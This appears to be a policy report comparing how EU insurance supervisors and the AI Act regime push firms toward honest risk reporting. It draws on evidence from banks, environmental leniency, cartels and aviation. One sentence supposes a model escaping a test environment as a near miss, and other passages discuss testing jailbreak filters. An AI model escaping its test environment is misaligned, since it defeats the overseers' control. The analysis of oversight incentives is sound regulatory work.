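A supervisor can still judge whether a firm searched seriously for risks by asking which tests it ran, who ran them, how much time they had and what result would have counted as a failure. METR judged Anthropic's search in this way when it criticized the company for relying on a small staff survey, and insurance supervisors can do the same with an ORSA. Any large penalty for concealment must be accompanied by such supervision, because the penalty alone gives firms more reason not to look for risks.

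### The penalty on honest bad news

The supervisor largely determines R, because it decides what happens after an honest report. If it raises an insurer's capital requirement every time an ORSA contains bad news, insurers will learn to report less bad news.

They can often do this without telling a provable lie. For the river-valley insurer, assuming a correlation of 0.75 between investment and insurance losses could lead to an add-on, while assuming 0.5 would probably avoid one. The evidence does not show which figure is right, so an insurer that has seen a competitor receive an add-on may choose 0.5 and sincerely defend it.

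A fine does little to deter an insurer from choosing an optimistic estimate. If the supervisor has a 1% chance of proving that the insurer chose the lower figure dishonestly, the fine F must be 99 times R. Penalties for concealment work much better against hidden facts, such as a deleted test. For estimates, the supervisor has to examine the method or reduce what the insurer loses by reporting a high figure.

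Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, found a related effect in a model of pollution control. When firms must report their own emissions, lower fines for exceeding the limit can, under plausible conditions, lead more firms to comply, contrary to the usual assumption. The result may carry over only partly to risk assessments, since an inspector can measure emissions but not the probability of a catastrophe.

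If an insurer reports that a severe flood would exhaust its own funds, the supervisor has to protect policyholders, even if doing so discourages honest reporting. But the supervisor can reduce the disadvantage of reporting in two ways. It can base its demands on the risk and make the same demands of every firm that has it, whether or not the firm reported it. It can also give an honest firm more say in the remedy, for instance by letting the insurer buy reinsurance before the supervisor considers a capital add-on.

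*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that AI developers may be reluctant to disclose stress test results that point to inadequate safeguards. It also argues that developers ultimately benefit from identifying worrying uses of their models, because they can deal with a risk before it leads to a serious incident or enforcement action.

A safety warning can also help a competitor. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, which showed rivals how capable the model was. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. A warning helps others defend themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research.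 The most advanced laboratories lose most from this, so they stay silent more often.

Paying laboratories to report is only a partial solution. Across much of the range Ding studied, a larger reward produces more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce the rival's reaction to warnings that remain public. This is an argument for keeping Model Reports confidential, at least while a danger is new, although outsiders then have less chance to check them. Ding's model leaves out much of what rivals learn in other ways, such as from published test scores, so a warning alone may have less effect in practice.

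### The people who write the report

Employees write a company's risk assessment, and their financial interests may differ from the company's. Suppose a product manager will get a €500,000 bonus if a model launches on time, and a failed safety test would delay the launch. If the manager deletes the test, the chance that anyone finds out is 0.2, and discovery would cost the manager the bonus. By the same formula, the personal penalty would have to be €2 million for honesty to pay. If the manager expects to have left with the bonus before the deletion is discovered, the penalty would have to be €2.5 million. A scandal might cost the company far more than this, but the manager would not bear that loss.

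Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, argue that when a firm's interests differ from those of its employees, the law must induce the firm to monitor them, investigate wrongdoing and report it. A large fine alone may discourage this, because a firm that investigates its staff produces evidence against itself. They favor high penalties, reduced for firms that carry out these duties. Even the most diligent firm would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that it has a reason to prevent wrongdoing.

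Supervisors can also punish individuals. *Battle for Our Souls* (2023) describes individual liability as a counterweight to self-interest. But Admati and colleagues show that a company can undo such penalties if the misconduct is profitable. It can give managers more shares, so that they gain more from the misconduct, or promise to cover their fines. Personal penalties that the company cannot reimburse, such as a ban from the industry, are therefore more reliable. Insurance supervisors can often ban directors, whereas fines under Article 101 of the AI Act fall on the provider.

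Reducing what employees lose by being honest is a cheaper remedy. If the people who run the safety tests earn the same whether the model passes or fails, and someone outside the product team decides on their promotion, their personal R is close to zero and hardly any threat of punishment is needed to keep them honest. Penalties should also distinguish lying from honest mistakes, because an engineer who fears punishment for a mistake may write a report so vague that nobody can prove it false.

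Whistleblowers affect the other part of the formula, the chance of discovery. If better protection for them raises that chance from 0.1 to 0.2, the penalty needed for a €100 million defect falls from €900 million to €400 million, a larger effect than most lawmakers could achieve by raising fines. However, employees can only reveal what somebody at the company has found out. Pfaff and Sanchirico mention whistleblowing as one way an investigation increases a firm's chance of getting caught. A cynical company might respond by running fewer tests or telling fewer people the results, so whistleblower protection also works best where the supervisor checks how well the firm looks for defects.

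### Cooperation or firm penalties?

*Responsive Regulation* (Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, 1992) makes the best-known case for a cooperative approach. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with advice and persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if a firm does not cooperate, and can close the business as a last resort. If the firm begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. Both EU regimes resemble this, since insurance supervisors usually question an insurer before issuing an order, and the AI Office prefers informal dialogue to formal requests.

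A cooperative supervisor keeps R low. A firm that expects a conversation and a reasonable deadline loses little by admitting a defect, and the supervisor hears about it sooner. Many firms also want to obey the law and have made a mistake. Treating them as criminals could make them resentful and lead them to communicate only through lawyers. The supervisor can still use the sanctions at the top of the pyramid against firms that abuse this trust.

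The weakness of such a regulator is that it may not deter a firm's first offense. If the only consequence of being caught hiding a defect is having to repair it, F is zero. Concealment then costs pR on average, which is less than R unless discovery is certain. A firm that cared only about money would therefore hide its first defect and become honest only after the regulator caught it. This could be dangerous with AI models, because a single concealed defect might do great harm.

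Admati and colleagues argue more broadly for firm penalties. They say many companies treat penalties as a cost of doing business, and cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are ever detected. If p is one-third, F must be twice R. In their model, large penalty reductions for self-reporting can increase total harm, because they make misconduct more profitable before the company reports it.

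This objection is serious for generous discounts but less so for small ones. Suppose a developer faces the maximum fine of €600 million and a 10% chance of discovery. Concealing a €100 million defect costs it 0.1 × (€600 million + €100 million) = €70 million on average. If the AI Office reduces the cost of reporting to €70 million, the developer reports and is no better off than before. If the cost falls to €20 million, the developer still reports, but it has much less reason to avoid such defects. Admati and colleagues also assume that companies pursue profit and that enforcement is too weak to stop them. These assumptions fit some firms better than others.

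The two approaches conflict less if the regulator bases its response on what the firm did rather than how often. An honest report of a serious danger, or a mistake made despite diligent work, would lead to dialogue and a deadline. Deliberate concealment would bring a large fine even for a first offence. Carelessness falls in between and probably calls for an order to repeat the search for risks, plus a fine if the firm ignored an obvious one.

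The supervisor has to know whether a firm was careless or dishonest, but it can seldom tell from the assessment itself. Friendly dialogue may not help either, because careless and dishonest developers will both apologize and offer to run the missing test. The supervisor should therefore ask for test logs and earlier drafts at the start, even from a firm that seems cooperative.

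## Do firms report more honestly when the consequences change?

Banks understate their risks more when they are short of capital, and weak insurers underestimate the claims they will have to pay. Both findings fit the reporting condition, because a weak firm has more to lose from honesty. There is less evidence that supervisors can change this behavior. Raising a bank's capital requirement after its forecasts repeatedly fail seems to have had little effect by itself. Leniency has led firms to confess to price-fixing and to file thousands of reports of mostly minor environmental violations.

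Much of the best evidence comes from banking, where researchers can compare a risk forecast with the next day's losses. No published study appears to have tested whether ORSAs or AI developers' risk reports become more honest when the consequences change, so any conclusion about them relies on analogy.

### Banks that are short of capital

Large banks estimate every day how much their trading business could lose. They usually use value-at-risk, the same measure as for the SCR, but over one day and at a 99% confidence level, so losses should exceed the estimate on only one trading day in 100. International rules let banks base part of their capital requirement on their own models of this risk, so a lower estimate lets them hold less capital. Supervisors call a day when the loss exceeds the estimate an exception. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions per quarter, and a bank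 with many more has probably underestimated its risk.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected such figures for 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. By their rough calculation, such a bank reported about 20% less risk than a truthful one. Capital charges for trading risk averaged about $1.7 billion per bank in 2008, so an understatement of that size would have reduced a bank's charge by around $330 million.

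Taking more risk would not by itself produce this pattern, because a bank's estimate should rise with its risk, and losses should still exceed the estimate on one day in 100. Begley and colleagues also controlled for lasting differences between banks and for market conditions in each quarter. They could not fully rule out that poor preparation for the financial crisis left some banks with both losses and poor models. But the effect was stronger in banks with large trading operations, which had more to gain from understating this risk.

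The understatement was worst when accurate figures mattered most. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the same shortfall in equity was associated with 4.35 additional exceptions. In the calm years from 2002 to 2006, the banks averaged only 0.09 exceptions per quarter, so if anything they were overstating their risk. Firms do not always understate their risk, even when doing so would save them money.

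*Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examines how banks arrive at low risk figures, using data on 17 banks from 2002 to 2019. It covers three choices that the rules leave open, including the simulation method and the amount of historical data. Depending on the choice, reported risk could be 10% to 50% lower. Banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to choose the more conservative option. A bank can therefore lower its estimate substantially without falsifying anything, much as the river-valley insurer could defend a correlation of 0.5.

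### Loans and insurance claims

Banks face the same temptation when they lend. From 2007, the new Basel II capital rules let large German banks use their own estimates of the probability that a borrower would default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans but not for others.

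*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this gradual introduction to compare estimates of default probability for the same borrower in the same year. Estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements. At a typical default probability of 0.38%, this difference reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The gap was larger at banks with little spare capital. Required capital for all loans under the new approach would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher if calculated from actual default rates.

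The banks seem to have had some idea of the danger, because they charged higher interest rates on these loans than on loans still under the old approach. But Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimate for an existing borrower when its loan moved to the new approach. Among new loans, however, estimates for those made in the year after the reform fell further short of actual default rates than estimates for those made in the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010.

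Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a loan officer who hears that a borrower is about to lose its main customer has less reason to record this if doing so raises the bank's capital requirement. The estimates can therefore become too optimistic without anyone altering a number. Supervisors had approved these models in advance, but this evidently did not prevent the problem.

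Insurers have a similar opportunity when they estimate unpaid claims. If an insurer sets aside €80 million for claims that end up costing €100 million, it overstates its own funds by €20 million until then. These reserves typically make up more than 40% of an American property-casualty insurer's liabilities, so a modest error can hide a serious weakness. Petroni (1992), in *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, found that managers of financially weak insurers underestimated their claims relative to other insurers, after allowing for outside economic factors.

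Later research found the same tendency among weak insurers, including outside the United States, and some also found that strong insurers set aside too much. This evidence is the closest to the ORSA, which also covers technical provisions. But an insurer's reserves can be checked against later payments, whereas many of the ORSA's estimates concern events that may never happen.

A sudden increase in capital requirements can also lead to misleading figures. In 2011, the European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank supervisors in the EU, told large banks to raise their capital ratios. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* that banks substantially inflated their regulatory capital by reducing the adjustments that the rules apply to it. Their book equity did not rise to match, and their risk did not fall. The extent of this inflation varied so much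 between countries that Mosk and colleagues suspect national authorities of treating their own banks leniently. National insurance supervisors could be tempted to do the same for insurers.

### Does a higher capital multiplier restrain understatement?

Bank rules include a consequence for repeated forecast failures that resembles a capital add-on. In simplified form, a bank's capital requirement for trading risk is

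Capital = multiplier × ten-day value-at-risk

The multiplier is normally 3. Under the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, which sets out the long-standing international rules, the supervisor counts the exceptions over about 250 trading days. An accurate model should have two or three. With five or more exceptions, the multiplier normally rises unless the bank can prove its model is sound. At ten, it rises to 4 almost automatically. In severe cases, the supervisor can forbid the bank to use its model.

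Suppose a bank's true ten-day value-at-risk is €100 million. If it reports this honestly, it normally needs €300 million of capital. The table gives the capital requirement if the bank reports only €80 million.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital on a reported €80 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | €240 million |
| 5 | 3.40 | €272 million |
| 6 | 3.50 | €280 million |
| 7 | 3.65 | €292 million |
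| 8 | 3.75 | €300 million |
| 9 | 3.85 | €308 million |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | €320 million |

The dishonest bank needs more capital than the honest one only if it has at least nine exceptions. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank that understates its risk by 20% has losses above its estimate on about 3% of days. By the Basel Committee's probabilities, it has a 52% chance of seven exceptions or fewer. Its average requirement after the test is about €290 million, compared with about €305 million for an honest bank, because even an accurate model sometimes produces enough exceptions by chance to raise the requirement. The dishonest bank also holds €60 million less capital until the exceptions accumulate.

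The multiplier therefore roughly corrects the understatement and adds almost no penalty, so F in the reporting condition is close to zero. This was largely deliberate, as the Basel Committee chose the increases to bring a faulty model back to the 99% standard and did not want to penalize banks for bad luck. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year, so a much heavier automatic penalty would hit an honest bank about once every nine years.

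The multiplier also brings closer scrutiny, which a bank may fear more than the extra capital. Begley and colleagues tested this by comparing banks on either side of the threshold of five exceptions. Banks with three or fewer exceptions in the previous three quarters could expect to stay below the threshold, and they averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter. Banks with four to eight could expect to reach or pass it, and they averaged 2.38. Among banks close to the threshold, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. Banks that could still avoid scrutiny seem to have been more careful than banks that expected it regardless.

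The test's obvious weakness is that a bank with a bad model will have many exceptions in one quarter and many in the next. Begley and colleagues reply that the quality of banks' models is unlikely to change abruptly at the threshold. That is reasonable, but the group above the threshold had only 24 observations.

In *Banks’ Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) is more pessimistic about whether the rules lead banks to correct their models. Using data on 17 banks from 2002 to 2019, she estimated that each additional exception in the past year made a bank about 10 percentage points less likely to revise its model and 4 points less likely to adopt a stricter one. Of the 252 revisions she recorded, 146 reduced the capital requirement. After supervisors had imposed extra capital, banks that revised their models had about four times as many exceptions. Turbulent markets may explain part of this, because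 they cause both penalties and further exceptions.

Sizova also compared what banks could gain and lose. Looser models cut capital requirements by more than $125 million on average, whereas the multiplier added at least $11 million per quarter. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, because the second figure is a minimum and includes many quarters in which a bank had no penalty. Still, $11 million is probably not a strong deterrent for a bank of this size.

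More detailed reporting rules did not clearly help. After the United States introduced such rules for trading risk in 2013, American banks reported about 35% less risk than the other banks in the sample and had about 50% more exceptions, which are losses larger than a bank's risk estimate. Only six of the banks were American, and a new law was restricting their trading at about the same time. The law could explain why they reported less risk, but not why their losses exceeded their estimates more often.

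Better supervision is a more promising remedy. In Sizova's data, revised models had fewer exceptions in countries with more supervisors per bank, and better-trained supervisors seemed to reduce the problem among banks that already had a penalty. She concludes that the quality of supervision probably matters more than the quantity. The evidence is only a correlation across countries, which differ in many other ways.

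Under newer international rules, the deterrent is about as weak as before, relative to the capital at stake. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* lets the multiplier rise from 1.50 to 2.00, which is still an increase of one third. Sizova fears that these rules will make matters worse because they halve the maximum increase in the multiplier, but they also halve its starting point.

### Leniency for environmental violations

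Under its Audit Policy, in force since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces or waives penalties for companies that find their own violations and report them. A company normally has to report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. It must also report the violation before the EPA would probably have found it. Repeated violations do not qualify, nor do those that caused serious harm or may have posed an imminent and substantial danger.

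According to the National Law Review, more than 10,000 companies have used the policy to report violations at nearly 28,000 facilities. About 55% of the violations concerned a law that makes companies disclose information about hazardous chemicals, and 17% concerned the Clean Air Act. The EPA now has an online portal that processes routine reports automatically.

These numbers are weak evidence of whether firms report serious violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico, in *Big field, small potatoes* (2004), compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, more often a paperwork failure and less often illegal emissions. Companies may have chosen not to report serious violations, as the theory predicts when reporting still harms them. But the policy excludes some of the worst cases, so their absence does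 not prove concealment.

Inspections may encourage companies to report their own violations. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to do so if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action, or if self-reported violations were immune from prosecution. Earlier research found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the self-reporting policy, so the question remains open. Regulators also tend to inspect facilities where they expect problems, and those facilities have more to report. Short and Toffel's result still fits the reporting condition, since a recent inspection makes discovery seem more likely and immunity reduces the legal risk of reporting.

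*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examined a separate question, whether companies that report violations then behave better. It used inspection data from 1991 to 2003 on American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. The study measured accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from leaking tanks, because regular self-audits should prevent some of these. On average, facilities that had reported a violation and committed to auditing themselves had fewer such releases afterward, and regulators inspected them less.

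Toffel and Short found evidence of both effects only among facilities with clean past records, so a single confession from a facility with past violations was not a reliable sign that it had reformed. Even among facilities with clean records, the policy may not have caused the improvement. A company might, for example, hire a capable safety manager who both reports an old violation and repairs the tanks. The facilities also report their own toxic releases, so the study partly relies on the honesty it was meant to assess.

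### Changing who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence of cause and effect, although it tested outside auditors, not self-reports. Factories there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) worked with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their results were accurate.

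Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, but 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The regulator changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does show that reports can become much more honest within two years when the people writing them no longer depend on the firm and expect someone to check their work.

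### Leniency for cartels

Companies that secretly agree on prices have a particular reason to confess, because any of their partners could confess first. In 1993, the US Department of Justice began to guarantee immunity from criminal prosecution to the first cartel member to come forward before an investigation began. The immunity also covered employees who cooperated, and a company could sometimes get it after an investigation had started. Applications rose from about one a year under the earlier policy, which made leniency less certain, to roughly one a month.

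More leniency applications could mean that leniency exposed more cartels or that there were more cartels to expose. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for a pattern that would distinguish the two. If leniency improves detection, cartel discoveries should jump soon after the reform. If it also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level. Miller found both changes in 20 years of American cases. He estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and reduced the rate at which new cartels formed by 59%.

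The exact percentages depend on Miller's model, because nobody can count undetected cartels. The reform also applied to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group, and other changes in enforcement during the 1990s may have contributed. Even so, the fall after the initial rise is hard to explain if leniency merely rewarded firms that would have been caught anyway. This is the best evidence that rewarding confession can increase both honesty and compliance, at least where several guilty firms can report one another.

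### Protected reporting in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of mistakes that have usually caused no harm. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, launched the program in 1975. NASA has collected the reports since 1976, because pilots might not confide in the FAA, which could punish them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others describe what went wrong, and NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports.

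A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended license. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty. This protection has several limits:

- the violation must have been inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified;
- the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years.

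The FAA also may not use the reports themselves as evidence in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. So the program protects people who report honest mistakes, but not a pilot who reports deliberately flying drunk.

The system has received well over a million reports. These can show that a hazard exists, such as a confusing runway sign that several pilots have misread, but not how common it is, because reporting is voluntary and people have different reasons to do it. For example, a pilot has more reason to report an error if they think a controller noticed it. If pilots made 4,000 altitude errors in one year and reported a quarter of them, then made 3,000 the next year and reported half, reports would rise from 1,000 to 1,500 even though errors had fallen by 25%.

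It is hard to say how much the immunity itself improves candor or safety. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by congressional auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national evaluation of the program's overall effectiveness. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, navigation equipment and training have also improved. The volume of reports does suggest that many professionals will describe their mistakes if doing so does them little harm and someone other than the regulator receives the report.

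### Which findings should carry over to AI?

The tendency to understate risk when honest reporting would hurt the firm should carry over well from banks to AI developers. A developer about to release a model is short of time, as a weak bank is short of capital, and a bad test result could delay the release while competitors move ahead. Developers also have more freedom than banks in choosing their methods, so the studies of banks suggest that optimistic choices of tests and assumptions are likely to be a bigger problem than deleted results. The size of the effect does not carry over, so these studies are not evidence that AI developers understate their risks by 20%.

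The capital multiplier is much harder to transfer because it needs a long record of forecasts and outcomes. A bank provides about 250 comparisons of forecasts with outcomes a year. If a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year and it is really 1 in 100, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. The error would become clear only after the harm had happened.

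Supervisors can apply the same statistics to claims that they can test more often. Suppose a developer reports that its filter blocks 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Evaluators could make 250 independent attempts and count how many get through. A filter that blocks only 97% would have about an 87% chance of letting at least five through, compared with 11% for one that blocks 99%. This would check one part of the risk assessment, though real attackers may be more inventive than the evaluators.

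Experience with the EPA's policy suggests that AI developers would seek leniency mostly for minor defects, particularly if serious ones still led to delays or lawsuits. Past compliance helped identify the American companies whose confessions could be taken seriously, but AI developers have hardly any record under the AI Act. There are also too few of them for the kind of statistical comparisons made between thousands of American facilities. But the AI Office can get to know each leading developer individually, which the EPA could never do with all the facilities it regulates.

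Of these results, the ones on cartels probably apply least to AI developers. A developer that hides a failed test usually has no partner company that could confess first. Several of its employees may know about the test, but they have little reason to be the first to report it to the AI Office, because the AI Act offers whistleblowers protection but no reward.

The Gujarat experiment is more relevant, because AI developers often choose and pay the outside experts who test their models. Paying these experts independently and repeating their checks should make them more candid, if there are enough qualified people to do the work twice.

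Protected reporting could help with near misses, such as a model that gets out of a test environment but does no damage. Anonymity would be harder than in aviation, because few companies build the most advanced models, so the details of an incident might identify the developer.

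## What would happen to the same flawed assessment under each regime?

An insurer with a flawed ORSA would probably be ordered to correct it, and might have to hold more capital until its risk fell. An AI developer with a flawed Model Report would first have to answer questions, and might then have to strengthen its safeguards, limit its model or pay a fine. Like the American aviation rules, both regimes treat an honest mistake more mildly than concealment.

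To make the comparison clear, the danger stays the same in all four cases and only the firm's conduct changes. The insurer is the river-valley company from the earlier examples. It has own funds of €150 million and an SCR of €111 million, which should be €131 million because a flood would damage both its investments and the houses it insures. The AI developer has annual turnover of €20 billion. Its model can give attackers real help, and the filter meant to prevent this often fails. In case A nobody looked for the danger, in case B careful staff misjudged it, in case C the firm hid it, and in case D the firm reported it.

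| Case | First step | What the supervisor must show | Time until it takes effect | Likely cost | Does it end with the repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careless insurer | Remediation order | The ORSA omits a material risk | Months | Staff time, plus about €1.6 million a year if an add-on follows | The order does; the add-on ends when the SCR fits the risk |
| A: careless developer | Dialogue or information request | For a request, a legal basis and purpose; for a fine, negligence | Weeks for a request, perhaps a year or more for a fine | A fine of up to €600 million | Not the fine |
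| B: mistaken insurer | Questions, then perhaps an add-on | The risk differs significantly from the formula's assumptions | Months | About €1.6 million a year | Yes, when the SCR fits the risk |
| B: mistaken developer | Dialogue or model evaluation | For ordered safeguards, a serious concern after an evaluation | Months | Better safeguards and some lost sales, but no fine | Probably |
| C: concealing insurer | Inspection, then an order | For an order, the omission; for a fine or ban, whatever national law requires | Months, or longer for a fine | As in case A, plus a possible fine and directors' jobs | The order and add-on do; a fine does not |
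| C: concealing developer | Information request, or interim measures if urgent | For a fine, intent or negligence; for interim measures, urgency and an apparent breach | Days for interim measures, perhaps a year or more for a fine | Lost sales and a fine of up to €600 million | Not the fine |
| D: honest insurer | Talks about a remedy, then perhaps an add-on | The same as in case B | Months | Reinsurance, or about €1.6 million a year | Yes, when the SCR fits the risk |
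| D: honest developer | Dialogue and commitments | Nothing further if the developer offers adequate commitments | Weeks | Better safeguards and some lost sales; a fine only if it culpably failed to mitigate the risk | Commitments can end the case |

The times are rough estimates because the law sets few deadlines for supervisors. The €1.6 million is the yearly cost of a €20 million add-on if the insurer keeps its solvency ratio at 135% and capital costs 6%. The figure also depends on an internal model being too expensive for this insurer to develop, since the supervisor would otherwise have to consider that option first.

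### The same capital, whatever the insurer did

All four insurers could receive the same €20 million add-on. The SCR understates the risk by 18%, which is above the 15% threshold, and the supervisor does not have to consider who is at fault. The insurer's conduct affects which further measures follow, such as an order, a fine or the removal of a director.

This is fair to an insurer that made an honest mistake, but it puts the insurer that reported its flood risk at a disadvantage. An add-on applies only from the date in the supervisor's decision, so the insurer that reported starts paying at once, while the careless or concealing insurer pays nothing until the supervisor finds out. If that takes three years, the insurer that did not report saves about €4.9 million, which the add-on does not recover. Only a fine or a penalty for the directors could make failing to report the risk more expensive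 than reporting it, and supervisors have seldom imposed either for a weak ORSA.

A fine under the AI Act can depend on past conduct, including how long the breach lasted. The developer that concealed a failed test for three years could therefore pay more than one that concealed it for a month. But fines take a long time to impose. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest online platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

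The Commission can act much faster against a developer that conceals a flaw if the danger is urgent, because it can use interim measures to keep a model off the market before proceedings begin. Its procedural rules also give it some protection against closing a case too easily. If the proceedings began with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, the Commission must hear that company before closing them, and the company may know that the filter still fails.

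### When carelessness turns out to be harmless

The regimes differ most in how they treat a careless assessment of a risk that turns out to be small. Suppose a developer never tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks, and the AI Office then runs the tests itself and finds the model useless to attackers. The developer was lucky, and it may use the same poor method for its next model.

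An insurance supervisor could order a better assessment in this situation, as Finanstilsynet did with DSV Insurance. The Commission would have no serious concern about the model, so it could not order safeguards, and its power to order a new assessment is doubtful. It could fine the developer for negligence or try to persuade it to improve. Persuasion would probably work in most cases, since a developer would rather run a few tests than defend itself against a fine.

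For the developer that made an honest mistake, its test records matter more than its conclusion. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue about internal tests and safeguards before it requests access to a model. If the developer can show that its tests were thorough, it has a good defense against a fine, although it may still have to repair the filter. Diligence likewise protects the insurer with the best available flood maps from punishment, but not from a capital add-on.

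### When the firm reports the danger itself

Even if a developer admits in its Model Report that the filter often fails, Article 93 lets the Commission order safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. On a literal reading, the AI Office would have to test the model to establish what the developer had already reported. The Commission can avoid this delay by accepting binding commitments, so a developer that submits a repair plan with its report could resolve the matter quickly. The Commission could instead restrict the model's availability.

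The consequences for the insurer depend largely on how likely the reported loss is. Suppose its ORSA finds that a flood expected once in 100 years would exhaust its own funds of €150 million. Its one-in-200-year loss must then be at least €150 million, so the add-on would be at least €39 million, and its solvency ratio would fall from 135% to 100% or less. If the ratio fell below 100%, the insurer would also need a recovery plan. But if the flood were expected only once in 1,000 years, the SCR might need no correction, because it is not meant to cover losses that rare. The supervisor might only suggest more reinsurance.

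The AI Act offers no such dividing line, so two officials could read the same honest Model Report and reach different conclusions.

### Licenses, supervisors and degrees of pressure

An insurer needs a license before it sells its first policy, though it does not need approval for each new product. Its supervisor has already examined the company and its directors before any trouble starts, and can withdraw the license later. An AI developer needs no EU approval for itself or its models, so it can sell a model unless the Commission intervenes. The Commission may still hear from developers at least as often as supervisors hear from insurers, since the most capable models normally need updated reports twice a year and many insurers send only one ORSA a year.

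The group of models under supervision may also change. The European Commission says the computing threshold for systemic risk is under review.

The same weak ORSA might lead to a published order in Denmark and a private letter elsewhere, whereas the Commission enforces the rules for all AI developers. Christoph sees this single enforcer as an advantage over the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly. But if the Commission's AI Office misses a defect, no other authority enforces these rules.

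Supervisors can also adjust an add-on more precisely than the Commission can adjust most of its measures. An add-on can be €5 million or €50 million, depending on the risk. A fine can vary in size but does not reduce the danger. Withdrawing a model does reduce it, at least in the EU, but affects every customer, including those who use the model for harmless work. Cornelißen notes that in September the Commission publicly mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents for the first time. The threat of a recall is credible after a serious break-in, but less credible when a developer has only omitted a test, because the harm to customers could easily exceed the benefit.

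The Commission can choose a milder restriction, but the AI Act does not specify how strict the restriction should be for a given weakness, and the Commission has no capital requirement to raise instead.

### Compulsory insurance and reserves

The AI Act does not require developers to hold liability insurance or financial reserves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance for the few companies that develop the most advanced models. Each developer would need cover of about $2 billion or more for specified catastrophes, and insurers could not exclude attacks with biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

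The premium could work somewhat like a capital add-on. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If the insurer raised its rate from 6% to 8% because a developer had tested its model poorly, the developer would pay an extra $40 million a year until its testing improved. The insurer could also refuse cover until the developer installed a particular safeguard.

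But Trout expects the market to fail if the required cover goes much beyond $500 million. The proposed solution is a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together, as American nuclear operators did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members would have reason to watch one another because they would share the cost of a disaster. If the developers could not agree to form a mutual, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly.

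Trout would not let a developer use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive would do little to challenge the parent's view of its own risks. Letting developers hold a minimum reserve instead of buying insurance has the same weakness. The reserve could compensate victims, but no outsider would need to examine the developer's tests before deciding whether to bear the risk.

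*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favors an industry mutual and suggests adding catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds put up money in advance and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster occurs. The bonds could cover losses too large for insurers, but they are expensive and cannot replace an organization that sets standards and audits developers. The paper also proposes strict liability for certain catastrophes, so that a developer would have to pay even if nobody could prove it was at fault.

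A proposal in a Lawfare article would go further by making the leading developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for. If a developer caused €50 billion of damage and could pay only €30 billion, the others would have to pay the remaining €20 billion. This would give them a strong reason to ask about each other's safeguards, but they may struggle to get honest answers because they are competitors and guard their test results closely.

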